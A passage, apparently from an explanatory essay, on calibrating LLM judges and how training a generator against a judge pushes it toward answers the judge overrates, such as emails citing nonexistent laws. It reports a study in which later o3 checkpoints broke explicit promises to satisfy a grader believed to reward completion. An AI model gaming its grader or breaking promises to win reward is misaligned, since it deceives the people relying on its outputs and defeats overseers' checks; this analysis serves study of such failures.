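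In transfers between eight kinds of task, a correction fitted to the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one fitted to just 16 labels from the new task. These labels came from automatic checks of correctness. Sixteen labels can improve a judge's probabilities, but they are too few to guarantee close agreement. Even if the judge agreed with all 16, the binomial bound would still allow a disagreement rate of up to 17%.

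Other methods adjust the threshold continuously, making it stricter after errors and looser after correct verdicts. They can keep the long-run error rate near a target without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. But they need a steady supply of human labels, and the error rate can exceed the target for a month even if the long-run average is near it.

### Training the generator against the judge

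The changes described so far happen for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes. But if a developer trains the generator to get high scores from the judge, the generator shifts toward answers the judge overrates.

A standard form of this training rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of each answer y becomes

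new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(J(y)/τ)

where J is the judge's score and a smaller τ allows the model to move further. Suppose again that 1% of a model's emails cite a law that doesn't exist. The judge gives those emails a score of 1.0 and all others 0.6. With τ = 0.1, the share of emails with a fake citation rises from 1% to 36%. With τ = 0.05 it rises to 97%. A calibration set of 300 emails from before the training would contain about three of them, and a certificate based on it would describe a kind of output that the model has mostly stopped producing.

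Cases from before and after such training are not exchangeable, because the judge's scores determine how they differ. Raising N, the number of candidates, has a similar effect, but N limits how much likelier a bad draft can become. With training, the limit depends on τ. The odds of an email with a fake citation, relative to all other emails, rise by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 in the first case and e⁸ ≈ 2,981 in the second. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

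More recent evidence suggests that training can also teach a model to follow its grader in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and another copy on documents that stated the reverse. Then they gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise:

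| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed programming style preferences more than the earlier ones did, while their response to other parties' supposed preferences changed comparatively little. These models had no safety training, and the graders were not judges of emails, so the numbers don't carry over to ordinary chatbots. But the results show that a model's answers can depend on what it has learned about the grader.

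This makes calibration harder. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Labels from those cases can't show which model we have, just as the judge's outputs couldn't show which of the two worlds we were in.

Calibrating after training, on fresh answers from the trained model, restores the guarantee until training resumes. The new guarantee may be much less useful, though, because the model has learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly favors. Selecting with a different judge from the one used in training should also help, but only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

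Choosing which pairs a judge labels can also stop its errors from cancelling out. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a team that picks the most informative pairs for a judge to label. Suppose the judge favours longer answers to questions about law and shorter answers to questions about cooking, so it has no preference for length on average. If most of the informative pairs are about law, a reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn to prefer long answers. Du and colleagues therefore allow for the judge's likely errors when they choose the pairs. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this lowered their measure of regret by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored those errors when choosing pairs.

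People can also write answers specifically to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and a certificate based on ordinary answers offers no protection against that.
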